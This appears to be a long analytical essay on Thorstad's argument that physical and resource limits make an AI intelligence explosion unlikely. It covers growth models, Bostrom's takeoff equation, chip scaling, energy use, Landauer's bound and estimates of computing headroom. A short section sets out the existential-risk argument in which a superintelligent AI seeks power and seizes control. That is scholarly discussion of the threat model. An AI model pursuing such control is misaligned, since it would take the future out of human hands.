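# Thorstad's physical-constraints argument against the singularity hypothesis

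## The singularity hypothesis and Thorstad's case against it

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond humans and transforms history. The philosopher David Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, considers this improbable. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence would grow so fast for so long. The fourth, the physical-constraints argument, is that finite resources and the laws of physics limit growth, as they have limited improvements in computer chips.

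Thorstad's arguments are meant to put the burden of proof on people who predict a singularity, and he concludes that nobody should place substantial confidence in the hypothesis until they meet it. He does not argue that a singularity is impossible. In one place he writes that the hypothesis's falsity "should be uncontroversial", but his arguments support the more modest conclusion. In a *Summary* for the Global Priorities Institute, which issued the paper in draft, Riley Harris also takes Thorstad to be making the modest claim that the hypothesis is unlikely unless stronger evidence turns up.

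### The definition

In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than any person at every such activity would therefore be better at designing machines, and its successor would be better still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and the period of accelerating growth it is supposed to drive is called the intelligence explosion.

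Thorstad builds his definition on the first anthology on the subject, *Singularity Hypotheses*, by Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012). The contributors to that debate disagreed even about whether machines or enhanced humans would bring about the singularity. Their accounts all shared two features, acceleration in some quantity and a discontinuity in human history, which Eden and colleagues took together as necessary and sufficient. The quantity was calculations per dollar for some authors and economic output for others. Thorstad makes the choice of quantity a separate component and picks general intelligence. The hypothesis he attacks is that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until there is a fundamental break in history, after which those agents will control human destiny.

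The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel say a singularity would require growth to at least two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Some critics of the singularity hypothesis deny that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion, or that AI will get anywhere near the human level. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that the notion is coherent and that AI will get near that level, and disputes only the hypothesized growth. In an interview for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, recorded in October 2025, he explained why objecting to the word "intelligence" does not settle much. If AI scores on a bundle of a hundred reasoning tests shot far past human scores at an accelerating pace, he argued, nobody would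 be reassured to hear that this "is not intelligence".

### Kinds of growth

Much of the dispute depends on what "accelerating" means. Suppose four quantities start at 1. The first grows linearly, adding 1 every year. The second grows exponentially, doubling every two years. The third grows logistically, starting at almost the same pace as the exponential but leveling off toward a ceiling, here set at 100. The fourth grows hyperbolically. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, and it reaches infinity at a finite date, here year 20.

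| Growth | Start | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Exponential | 1 | 32 | 724 | 1,024 |
| Logistic | 1 | 24 | 88 | 91 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | 20 | infinite |

For most of the period, the hyperbolic quantity has grown the least of the four, and nearly all of its growth comes in the last few months.

Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, since the yearly gain gets bigger while the percentage gain stays the same. It can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years. Chalmers models the explosion as exponential, but most authors have wanted something faster, usually hyperbolic growth.

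The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes the rate of change of intelligence as a ratio. On top is optimization power, meaning design effort weighted by its quality. Underneath is recalcitrance, the amount of effort that one more unit of improvement costs. At first only humans work on the system. Their effort is a constant c, and the system's capacity I doubles every 18 months, so dI/dt = cI. For constant effort to produce that result, recalcitrance has to fall as 1/I. Then the system starts to contribute effort in proportion to its own intelligence, and the equation becomes

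dI/dt = (c + I)I.

Bostrom starts the clock at the crossover, the moment when the system's own contribution equals the human one. If the level of intelligence at that moment counts as 1, the same equation reads

dI/dt = kI(1 + I), with k = ln 2 / 18 per month,

and its solution is

I(t) = e^(kt) / (2 − e^(kt)).

The denominator reaches zero when e^(kt) = 2, which happens at exactly 18 months. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, as Bostrom says, and the next three take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. By the formula, the level reaches 1,000 times its starting value at 17.97 months. Bostrom gives 17.9, evidently rounded down, since the level at exactly 17.9 months is only about 260 times the starting value and takes about two more days to reach 1,000.

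Bostrom offers the model "for illustration only" and says its assumptions would fail as the system neared the physical limits to information processing, "if not sooner", so he is not predicting infinite intelligence. He concludes that a takeoff lasting between minutes and a few years looks more likely than a slower one, but he does not rule out a slower one.

### Why the growth has to last

Thorstad argues that a record of accelerating growth, even a long one, is weak evidence that the acceleration will continue. Many things grow hyperbolically for a while. In 1960 a group led by Heinz von Foerster fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, although Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinite population. The group's reasoning had something in common with the case for an intelligence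 explosion. They held that people who can communicate cooperate better as their numbers rise, so a larger population grows at a faster percentage rate. In the mid-2020s world population was a little over eight billion, far below the curve. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection in which it levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

A reader of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why the growth had to be sustained and whether a few days of explosion would be enough. Thorstad answered that brief acceleration would produce something like the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which is impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which nothing returns. The alternative would be one or a few sudden leaps to superintelligence. He thinks those are harder to defend,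 and they abandon recursive self-improvement, the original reason for expecting a singularity.

Thorstad and the reader were partly arguing about different things. Thorstad's definition requires growth across several orders of magnitude, however long it takes. Population rose about sixfold between 1800 and 2000, which is less than one order of magnitude. An AI that doubled in intelligence every seven hours would be more than a thousand times as intelligent after three days, and its growth would count as sustained under this definition. The reader's better point was that the break in history comes when humans stop being the smartest agents and lose control of their future, which might happen quite early in that growth. Thorstad treats such weaker versions of the hypothesis as a different claim that needs its own discussion.

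### Five reasons and a burden of proof

1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" Thorstad means that a claim has a low prior probability, that is, that it is implausible before anyone looks at the particular evidence for it. It is not enough to show that very fast growth is possible or that nothing rules it out.
2. Good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad locates the cause in the problems rather than in the people working on them, so he expects AI researchers to meet it too.
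3. Growth hits bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm as much as they like but cannot touch the remaining tenth, the whole will run at most ten times faster. A self-improving AI would have to clear every major obstacle of this kind, including slow ones like building factories.
4. Growth hits physical constraints, which are either limits on resources such as energy and capital or limits set by the laws of nature. Thorstad's example is Moore's law, the observed doubling, about every two years, of the number of transistors on a chip.
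5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware under it. The best chips held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, roughly 33 million times as many, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

The first reason sets the standard of evidence, and the others are grounds for expecting growth to slow unless shown otherwise. The starting probability makes a large difference. Suppose a person gives the hypothesis a 1 percent chance and then finds fairly strong evidence for it, ten times more likely to appear if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. That evidence raises the probability to about 9 percent. The same evidence would bring someone who started at 30 percent to above 80 percent.

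So a defender can either bring strong evidence or deny that the hypothesis was so implausible to begin with. One commenter under the *Summary* post did the latter. Some analyses of the world economy over the very long run find hyperbolic growth, and the commenter argued that it would not be extraordinary for this pattern to roughly continue, with rapid growth in machine intelligence as an unsurprising part of it. This is a fair challenge to the low prior, and Thorstad does not really answer it in his paper. But von Foerster's hyperbola also fitted many centuries of data, and it failed soon after he published it. The commenter also conceded that economic growth of this kind would not by itself show that machines will become orders of magnitude smarter than people.

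### Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then examines the two philosophical defenses he considers the strongest, to see whether either one meets the burden.

Chalmers (2010) relies on a proportionality thesis, under which a more intelligent designer is always better at designing intelligent systems, with an advantage in design at least proportional to its advantage in intelligence. If that holds, each generation of AI improves on the last by at least as much as the last improved on its own predecessor. Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly, observing that Alan Turing's design capacity was only a little greater than an average person's, but the difference in what they designed was enormous, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

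Thorstad makes two objections, and both look right. The first is that the example is a single observation from the 1930s or 1940s. Skeptics can agree that returns were high at the birth of computing, before anyone had made the easiest discoveries or used up any resources. They deny that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement, and one early observation is not evidence against that. The second is that the argument conflates intelligence with design capacity. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

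Bostrom gives more detail. Thorstad considers some of it plausible but insufficient to establish the singularity hypothesis. For instance, an AI might gain a lot by reading the entire Library of Congress, but humanity already has the Library of Congress and has gained only a limited amount from it. Thorstad argues that other suggestions, such as the idea that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap, restate the hope without adding evidence for it.

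That leaves the hyperbolic model, which depends on recalcitrance falling as 1/I. Bostrom bases this assumption on history, claiming that capacity doubled every 18 months under more or less constant effort, a rate roughly in line with Moore's law plus software advances. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant. Sustaining Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. The doubling was also in hardware capacity, which is not the same as intelligence.

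The more damaging of these two corrections is that intelligence lags behind hardware. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement, not per doubling. At the pace of Moore's law, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years while effort rose eighteenfold, so the effort behind each added transistor fell enormously. If transistor count still stands in for intelligence, putting the eighteenfold figure into Bostrom's equation makes the curve less steep but leaves it hyperbolic. But if each doubling of hardware adds one equal step of intelligence, then the effort needed for each step rose eighteenfold over the period, so recalcitrance increased and Bostrom's historical argument for the explosion fails. Much therefore depends on how intelligence is measured, a question that Thorstad had mostly agreed to set aside.

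### What Thorstad thinks follows

Thorstad's practical target is an argument for existential risk that he attributes to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It combines the singularity hypothesis with the claims that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal and that agents with very different goals will tend to seek similar means, such as power. Without an intelligence explosion, Thorstad argues, there is less reason to expect one AI system to leap ahead of all rivals and take control, or to have the extraordinary abilities described in the argument. He welcomes newer arguments for AI risk that do not rely on the singularity hypothesis, but he says their proponents must also show that slower-growing and less powerful systems could still gain control and cause an existential catastrophe, and that the danger is close enough to justify acting on it now.

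## The physical-constraints argument, premise by premise

Thorstad makes the physical-constraints argument in four short paragraphs, mostly about computer chips. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Rapid growth in nature often stops because it runs up against finite resources or the laws of physics.
2. Moore's law is coming to an end for both reasons. Chips use too much energy and overheat, the plants that make them cost too much, and transistors are nearing the size of atoms.
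3. Any workable path to better AI will eventually meet limits of both kinds, and they will not be easy to get past.
4. So there is good reason to expect the growth of AI's intelligence to slow.

More spending can loosen resource constraints, such as limits on energy or money, but not physical-law constraints, such as the size of an atom.

Premise 1 is modest and true. Bacteria in a dish stop multiplying when the food runs out. Growth also stops for other reasons. World population, Thorstad's main example of rapid growth that slowed, is leveling off because people are having fewer children, not because resources have run out.

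The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Difficulties with transistors are weak evidence about every possible way of improving AI, but premise 3 hardly depends on that evidence, because it includes the word "eventually" and nothing can keep growing forever with finite resources.

### How much follows

The premises and the conclusion could be true whether AI levels off in 2035 at twice human intelligence or in 2200 at a million times human intelligence. In the second case, the singularity hypothesis could be true as well. So the argument does not establish when the slowdown will begin or at what level of intelligence, and it does not show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Thorstad acknowledges that his reasons "will not imply that the singularity hypothesis is physically impossible", and claims only that its advocates carry a burden of proof.

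That sentence is not in the November 2022 working paper, where the argument also ends differently. There Thorstad wrote that when AI runs into limits that are hard to overcome, there is "a good chance that the growth of intelligence will slow". In the published text he adds that new resources or methods may get around some of the constraints, but he still expects growth to slow while people look for them, "and perhaps even thereafter".

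I think of this as a real concession, and it is easy to miss.

If people find a way around a limit, growth could pick up again, and the argument contains nothing against this except the word "perhaps". A chip industry that stalls for ten years and then finds a better kind of transistor has lost only ten years. A defender of the singularity hypothesis could accept such a delay, although an explosion with long pauses would look little like the one Bostrom describes.

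A reader of Harris's *Summary* asked what evidence, short of an actual intelligence explosion, would ever convince Thorstad. The complaint has some force against this argument in particular, because it gives no date or level for the limit, and so no amount of further progress would count against it. Another commenter replied to a similar criticism that the paper offers reasons for doubt, not decisive obstacles. That is fair, but how much doubt a limit justifies depends on how near it is, which Thorstad doesn't estimate.

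### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's bottleneck argument comes just before this one and is easy to confuse with it. A bottleneck is one slow part that holds back a process whose other parts could go faster. If a fraction p of the work goes s times faster and the rest does not speed up at all, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

For instance, making nine-tenths of the work ten times faster makes the whole only about 5.3 times faster, well short of the tenfold ceiling in Thorstad's example. The formula doesn't involve energy or atoms, and the slow tenth could equally be a wait for planning permission. Speeding up the slow part removes the bottleneck, whereas a physical constraint would remain even if every part of the process ran equally fast.

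The two overlap in practice because easing a resource constraint takes time. Somebody has to mine the materials, build the plant and generate the power, and Thorstad lists these delays among the likely bottlenecks.

Another reader of Harris's *Summary* objected that the inputs to AI can substitute for one another. Developers who are short of data can write algorithms that need less of it, or produce more data with extra compute (the amount of calculation available for training, running and experimenting with AI). This objection weakens the bottleneck argument more than the physical-constraints argument. Producing data with extra compute takes more chips and electricity, both of which are in limited supply, so better algorithms are the more promising substitute.

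### Why slow returns bring the limit closer

If intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, as Thorstad's fifth reason holds, any limit on hardware matters sooner. Suppose a machine reaches the human level after 40 doublings of hardware, and physical limits then allow hardware to grow another thousandfold, or about ten doublings. The table shows the level of intelligence this growth would produce under three assumptions. It also shows how much hardware the machine would need to reach 100 times the human level, the low end of Loosemore and Goertzel's range for a singularity.

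| How intelligence grows | Intelligence from 1,000 times the hardware | Hardware for 100 times the intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to hardware | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| As the square root of hardware | 32 times | 10,000 times |
| One equal step per doubling | 1.25 times | 2^3,960 times |

A limit that leaves ample room in the first row rules out a singularity through hardware alone in the other two. The last row resembles the linear gains that Thorstad reports for chess and Go. Its final number can't be taken literally, because chess ratings have no natural zero, so "100 times the rating" is meaningless. Still, the physical argument is much stronger if one accepts the fifth reason than if one rejects it.

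### Energy and heat

Premise 2 is the one anyone can check against the record. Thorstad writes that circuits need far more energy than they used to because engineers have packed so many more transistors into the same space. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary*, a reader asked whether this meant that energy use had risen faster than computation, which the reader said would be an important claim but a false one. Thorstad pointed to the literature on heat in chips and asked whether anyone really disputes that superintelligence will need a lot of energy, given that OpenAI's Sam Altman was calling for an energy revolution even to reach human-level AI.

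They were talking about different quantities. The reader was right that each calculation now takes far less energy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that the leading AI chips had doubled their calculations per unit of energy about every two years. Gianfagna (2024) reports in *TSMC Unveils the World's Most Advanced Logic Technology at IEDM* that the chipmaker TSMC has improved energy efficiency more than 140-fold since its 28-nanometer generation.

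Thorstad was right about heat. Chipmakers once benefited from Dennard scaling, a rule under which smaller transistors need proportionally less power. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy proportional to CV², where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and V is the voltage. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by 30 percent, each switch takes about a third of the energy. The transistor also switches about 1.4 times as often, so it uses about half the power. Because it takes up half the area, twice as many transistors fit on the chip, and the heat per square millimeter stays the same.

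The rule fails if the voltage stops falling. Capacitance still drops by 30 percent, but faster switching cancels the resulting reduction in power. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the space, so the heat per square millimeter doubles.

IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), a forecast from the engineers' professional association, dates Dennard scaling to before the 130-nanometer generation. It projects that energy per switch will fall by only about 11 percent per generation, because voltage and capacitance are falling more slowly. AI chips have improved much faster, so a good part of their gains probably came from better chip design rather than smaller transistors.

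Total energy use has risen anyway. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that demand for compute has outpaced gains in efficiency, and that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. At those rates, power grows about 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity about 3.3-fold. That implies a 43 percent yearly gain in computing per watt, close to the 40 percent that Epoch AI measured on the chips themselves. New power therefore accounts for more of the growth in computing capacity than efficiency does.

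In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Electricity has not stopped the growth of AI computing so far, but it has become one of the main resources developers must keep finding more of.

### Ten atoms wide

Thorstad writes that the best circuits use transistors "whose diameter is only ten times that of a typical atom". He cites a 2019 conference paper by Geoffrey Yeap and colleagues on TSMC's "5-nanometer" manufacturing process. TSMC's *Logic* research page has the abstract, which gives no diameter. The chip analyst Dick James read the full paper and complained that it contained no physical details, such as the spacing of the gates, which switch the current, or the fins, the thin silicon ridges that carry it.

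Outside analysts put the gate spacing at 48 to 50 nanometers, and James estimated the fin spacing at 25. The journalist Samuel K. Moore counts about five silicon atoms per nanometer in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), so those distances are roughly 240 and 125 atoms.

The figure of ten atoms probably comes from the name of the "5-nanometer" process, because 5 nanometers divided by half a nanometer, a high estimate of an atom's width, is ten. But "5 nanometers" is not the size of anything on the chip. Process names matched the length of the gate until the mid-1990s and then gradually diverged from it. Intel's "22-nanometer" transistors in 2011 had gates 26 nanometers long and fins 8 nanometers wide, so even the fins were about 40 atoms across.

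Even with the mistake corrected, Moore's law faces a physical limit. IEEE expected shrinking to level off around 2028, with gate spacing staying at about 38 nanometers and the channel under each gate at about 12 nanometers, or 60 atoms. With a shorter channel, the gate loses control of the current, and tighter spacing leaves too little room for the electrical contacts. Transistors therefore reach their physical limit well before they are ten atoms wide, so in this respect the limit is nearer than Thorstad's figure implies.

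The slowdown is already visible in products, much more in density than in efficiency. By the figures James gives, TSMC's 5-nanometer process made a typical phone chip 35 to 40 percent smaller, so it fit about 1.5 to 1.7 times as much into the same area. For its 2-nanometer process, scheduled for mass production in late 2025, TSMC reported that chip density rose by a factor of a little over 1.15. Both generations brought the same gains in speed or power, either 15 percent more speed or 30 percent less power.

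Engineers can get around the limit on shrinking transistors by building upward. Paolo Gargini, who leads the IEEE roadmap, told Samuel Moore that after about 2029 "the way forward is to stack". Two layers of transistors would nearly double the density, but they would also put more heat into the same area. IEEE calculated that if heat per unit of area had to stay constant, the average clock speed would stall at 0.8 gigahertz in 2034, compared with a standard speed of 3.1 gigahertz in 2020. This fits Thorstad's published wording well, because a new method gets around one constraint but another still slows progress.

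### Money

"We are also running out of capital", Thorstad writes, citing a 2016 article on the rising cost of chip plants. That cost did drive companies out of advanced chipmaking. Samuel Moore reported that by 2020 only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still pursuing the most advanced chips. But the claim is wrong about AI in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known AI data center in mid-2026 had capital costs of about $35 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and other equipment.

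Some of this money is borrowed, and lenders may not keep supplying it. The largest cloud companies have sold bonds to help pay for their data centers, and the Bank of England has warned about the risks of financing AI with debt. If lenders pulled back, growth could slow long before it reached a physical limit, though the Bank's warning is not evidence that the money has run out.

A better argument for Thorstad's side is that spending on compute can keep growing, but not at its current rate for long. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four more years at that pace would bring it to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of the current output of the United States.

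### More chips instead of denser ones

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on one chip, but AI developers can also get more computing power by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is more than sixfold in two years, compared with a doubling under Moore's law. Much of the growth comes from making more chips. For example, the total computing power of Google's AI chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65 percent, according to Epoch AI. The average chip was therefore only about 1.2 times as powerful as in the previous quarter.

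So transistor density is the wrong measure for premise 2, if the question is how much computing AI will have. The end of Moore's law would make each further gain more expensive, but it would not cap the total. It would turn a physical-law constraint into a resource constraint, since every additional chip needs money, factory capacity and electricity. If quarterly sales of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, they would increase a thousandfold in about seven and a half years. If efficiency kept improving by 40 percent a year, the chips sold in a quarter would by then need about 80 times as much electrical power as those sold now.

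The 2.5-fold rate is down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That earlier figure reflects the rush to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant sign of further slowing since 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that compute for training the leading language models has grown faster than the supply of chips, at about fivefold a year. It cannot do so indefinitely, because at those rates the largest training runs' share of the supply would double every year.

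Steady 2.5-fold annual growth is exponential and very fast, but hyperbolic growth requires the percentage rate itself to rise. Defenders of the singularity hypothesis can fairly answer that people, not self-improving machines, have done most of the designing and building so far. They would still need to explain how self-improving machines could get chip plants and power stations built ever faster, or could do without such facilities.

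## How far away the physical limits are

Defenders of the singularity hypothesis can accept physical limits but reply that they lie far above the human level. Chalmers (2010) made this point in *The Singularity*, before Thorstad's paper. He imagines machines that need two years of work, as they experience time, to design successors that are twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Each generation works twice as fast as the last, so the steps take two years, then one year, then six months, and speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics forbid this. But he doubts that human thought comes anywhere near the physical limits, so machines might still go far beyond it before reaching them.

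Chalmers gives no figures. Headroom, the factor by which something can still grow, varies greatly from one limit to another.

### Today's chips

The nearest limit is that of CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how many arithmetic operations such a chip could ever perform per joule, the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. Chips lose most of their energy switching transistors and charging the wires between them. Ho and colleagues set a plausible range for each quantity that affects these losses, such as the voltage, the wire length and the number of transistors that must switch per operation, and then sampled from the ranges many times.

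"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers for the maximum efficiency of CMOS processors. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying 4-bit ones, so the estimated limit is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times.

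Chipmakers have probably achieved some of this improvement already. If the leading chips have kept improving by 40 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, they are now about four times as efficient as the H100 from 2022. That leaves room for about a 50-fold improvement, which would take about twelve more years at the same pace.

This limit is close, but it matters less than it might because electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. At those prices, even free chips would make computing only eleven times cheaper unless they also used less energy. The limit also applies only to the present kind of chip. Ho and colleagues left out several alternatives, including chips that send signals as light and chips that calculate inside their memory.

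### Landauer's bound

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat for each bit it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The heat is released because, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it does not go to another part of the computer, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

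Landauer's bound applies to each bit erased, but engineers rate AI chips by arithmetic operations, each of which erases several bits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, point out that multiplying two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into 8, so at least 8 are erased. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. On that estimate, an operation must use at least 3 × 10^-20 joules.

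They estimate that the best chips of early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, a chip of late 2026 would perform nearly 2 × 10^13, using about 5 × 10^-14 joules per operation. That is about 17 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit and about 1.7 million times the minimum for the whole operation. The remaining room for improvement is therefore a little over six orders of magnitude. Using the minimum for one bit instead of the minimum for a whole operation would overstate it tenfold.

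Six orders of magnitude is probably too high an estimate for an ordinary computer. At exactly Landauer's minimum, stray heat would keep flipping the bits, and Ho and colleagues estimate that storing them reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Davidson and colleagues do not account for this extra energy, which reduces the room for improvement to four or five orders of magnitude.

It may be possible to avoid the bound, however, because it applies only to steps that lose information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which lose no information and in principle need not give off any heat. Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. But even a reversible computer would have to erase its errors, and Ho and colleagues note that the approach requires substantially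 redesigning the hardware.

### A laptop like a small piece of the Big Bang

Lloyd calculated the limits physics places on computation, setting aside engineering obstacles. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A one-kilogram computer that used all the energy in its mass would perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. It would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, and removing its errors would take roughly as much power as the sun emits. For a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd's estimate is about 10^40 operations per second.

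A laptop of Lloyd's day performed about 10^10 operations per second, forty orders of magnitude below the physical limit. He calculated that Moore's law would take 250 years to close that gap, but called it highly unlikely that the trend would last.

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman derived a limit for a whole civilization. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant matter eventually moves out of reach, so a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy, even with machines that travel at almost the speed of light. They calculated that this energy would be enough to process about 10^120 bits, and concluded that Moore's law could not last more than 600 years anywhere. This matches 400 doublings of 18 months each, starting from a single bit. Magnus Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, reports that Krauss later said our own civilization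 has less than 400 years left. Part of the difference is that computing power has already been doubling for more than a century.

Vinding stresses that nobody is likely to get near these limits. They rest on assumptions such as expansion at the speed of light, and engineering and cost will probably stop growth much earlier. This seems right, so a defender of the singularity hypothesis can't treat Lloyd's forty orders of magnitude as room for growth that AI will have. The figures in years also assume that computing keeps doubling at a steady pace, whereas an intelligence explosion would reach the same limits much sooner. How high the limits are matters more for the singularity hypothesis than when they would be reached.

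### Adding up the headroom

Davidson and colleagues estimated how far AI could advance through better software, better chips and more chips. They measured all three in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. For example, a program that does the same job with a tenth of the calculation counts as a tenfold gain.

| Source of growth | Headroom in orders of magnitude |
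|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 |
| Better chips of the present kind | about 2 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's bound | about 6 in total |
| More chips, powered from Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, using all of the sun's output | about 9 more |

In total, the physical limits are about 24 orders of magnitude away using energy captured on Earth, and 33 using all of the sun's energy. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note. They set aside human constraints such as regulation, and say progress could slow long before reaching these limits.

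Software is the largest entry and the least certain. They assumed that GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10^29 operations to train, compared with about 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. If the model's operations were as useful as the brain's, training could become five orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched human learning. They added another 4 to 12 for improvements beyond human learning, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not search systematically for the best learning algorithm. The software entry of 13 is the midpoint of the resulting range, 9 to 17.

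The estimate of five orders of magnitude for making more chips on Earth is easier to check, but reaching it would transform the planet. Davidson and colleagues suppose that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3 percent to 10–30 percent, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply another 3,000-fold. Vinding cites a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy that illustrates the scale of that increase in energy supply. If energy use grew tenfold every century, solar panels would have to cover all the land on Earth after a little under 350 years. By then energy use would have grown about 3,000-fold.

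A more cautious estimate would assume only the present kind of chip and the present supply of electricity. A fiftyfold gain in efficiency and a hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity would together allow 5,000 times as much computation, or nearly four orders of magnitude more. Even on this estimate, AI would use a very large part of the world's electricity.

How much 5,000 times the hardware would raise intelligence depends on how intelligence grows with hardware. If it grows in proportion, it reaches 5,000 times the human level. If it grows as the square root, it reaches about 70 times, just short of Loosemore and Goertzel's range. If each doubling of hardware adds one step of equal size, with the human level again at step 40, intelligence reaches 1.3 times the human level, and even the full 24 orders of magnitude would raise it to only three times. A distant limit on computing therefore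 helps the defender only if Thorstad is wrong about how slowly intelligence grows with hardware.

### What a ceiling prevents

Suppose instead that returns are as good as Bostrom's model assumes, and that growth follows his curve until it hits a ceiling at K times the starting level. On his curve the level after t months is x / (2 − x), where x = 2^(t/18). Setting this equal to K and solving for t gives the time of arrival in months:

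t = 18 × log2(2K / (1 + K))

| Ceiling (K) | Months until growth reaches it | Time left before the curve would reach infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 10.5 months |
| 10 | 15.5 | 2.5 months |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 17.97 | 19 hours |
| 1,000,000 | just under 18 | about a minute |

Every ceiling in the table prevents infinite intelligence, which nobody in this debate expects. A ceiling of 10 would also prevent a singularity in Loosemore and Goertzel's sense, if the starting level is roughly human. A ceiling of 1,000 would prevent almost none of the outcomes people worry about, and it would not delay them.

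Real growth would probably slow before it reached the ceiling, but this makes little difference if the ceiling is high. If the growth rate in Bostrom's equation falls in proportion to the remaining room, as in logistic growth, intelligence reaches 99 percent of a ceiling of 1,000 after 18.3 months. With a ceiling of 10, reaching 99 percent takes about 30 months.

### The shortest possible cycle

Bostrom's equation also assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that it limits growth in a way most models have missed.

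Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many cycles fit before that date. Cycles lasting half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would fit, because those times add up to one year. Cycles lasting a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on would not, because that sum grows without limit. Infinitely many cycles also can't fit if each has to last some minimum time, even one second.

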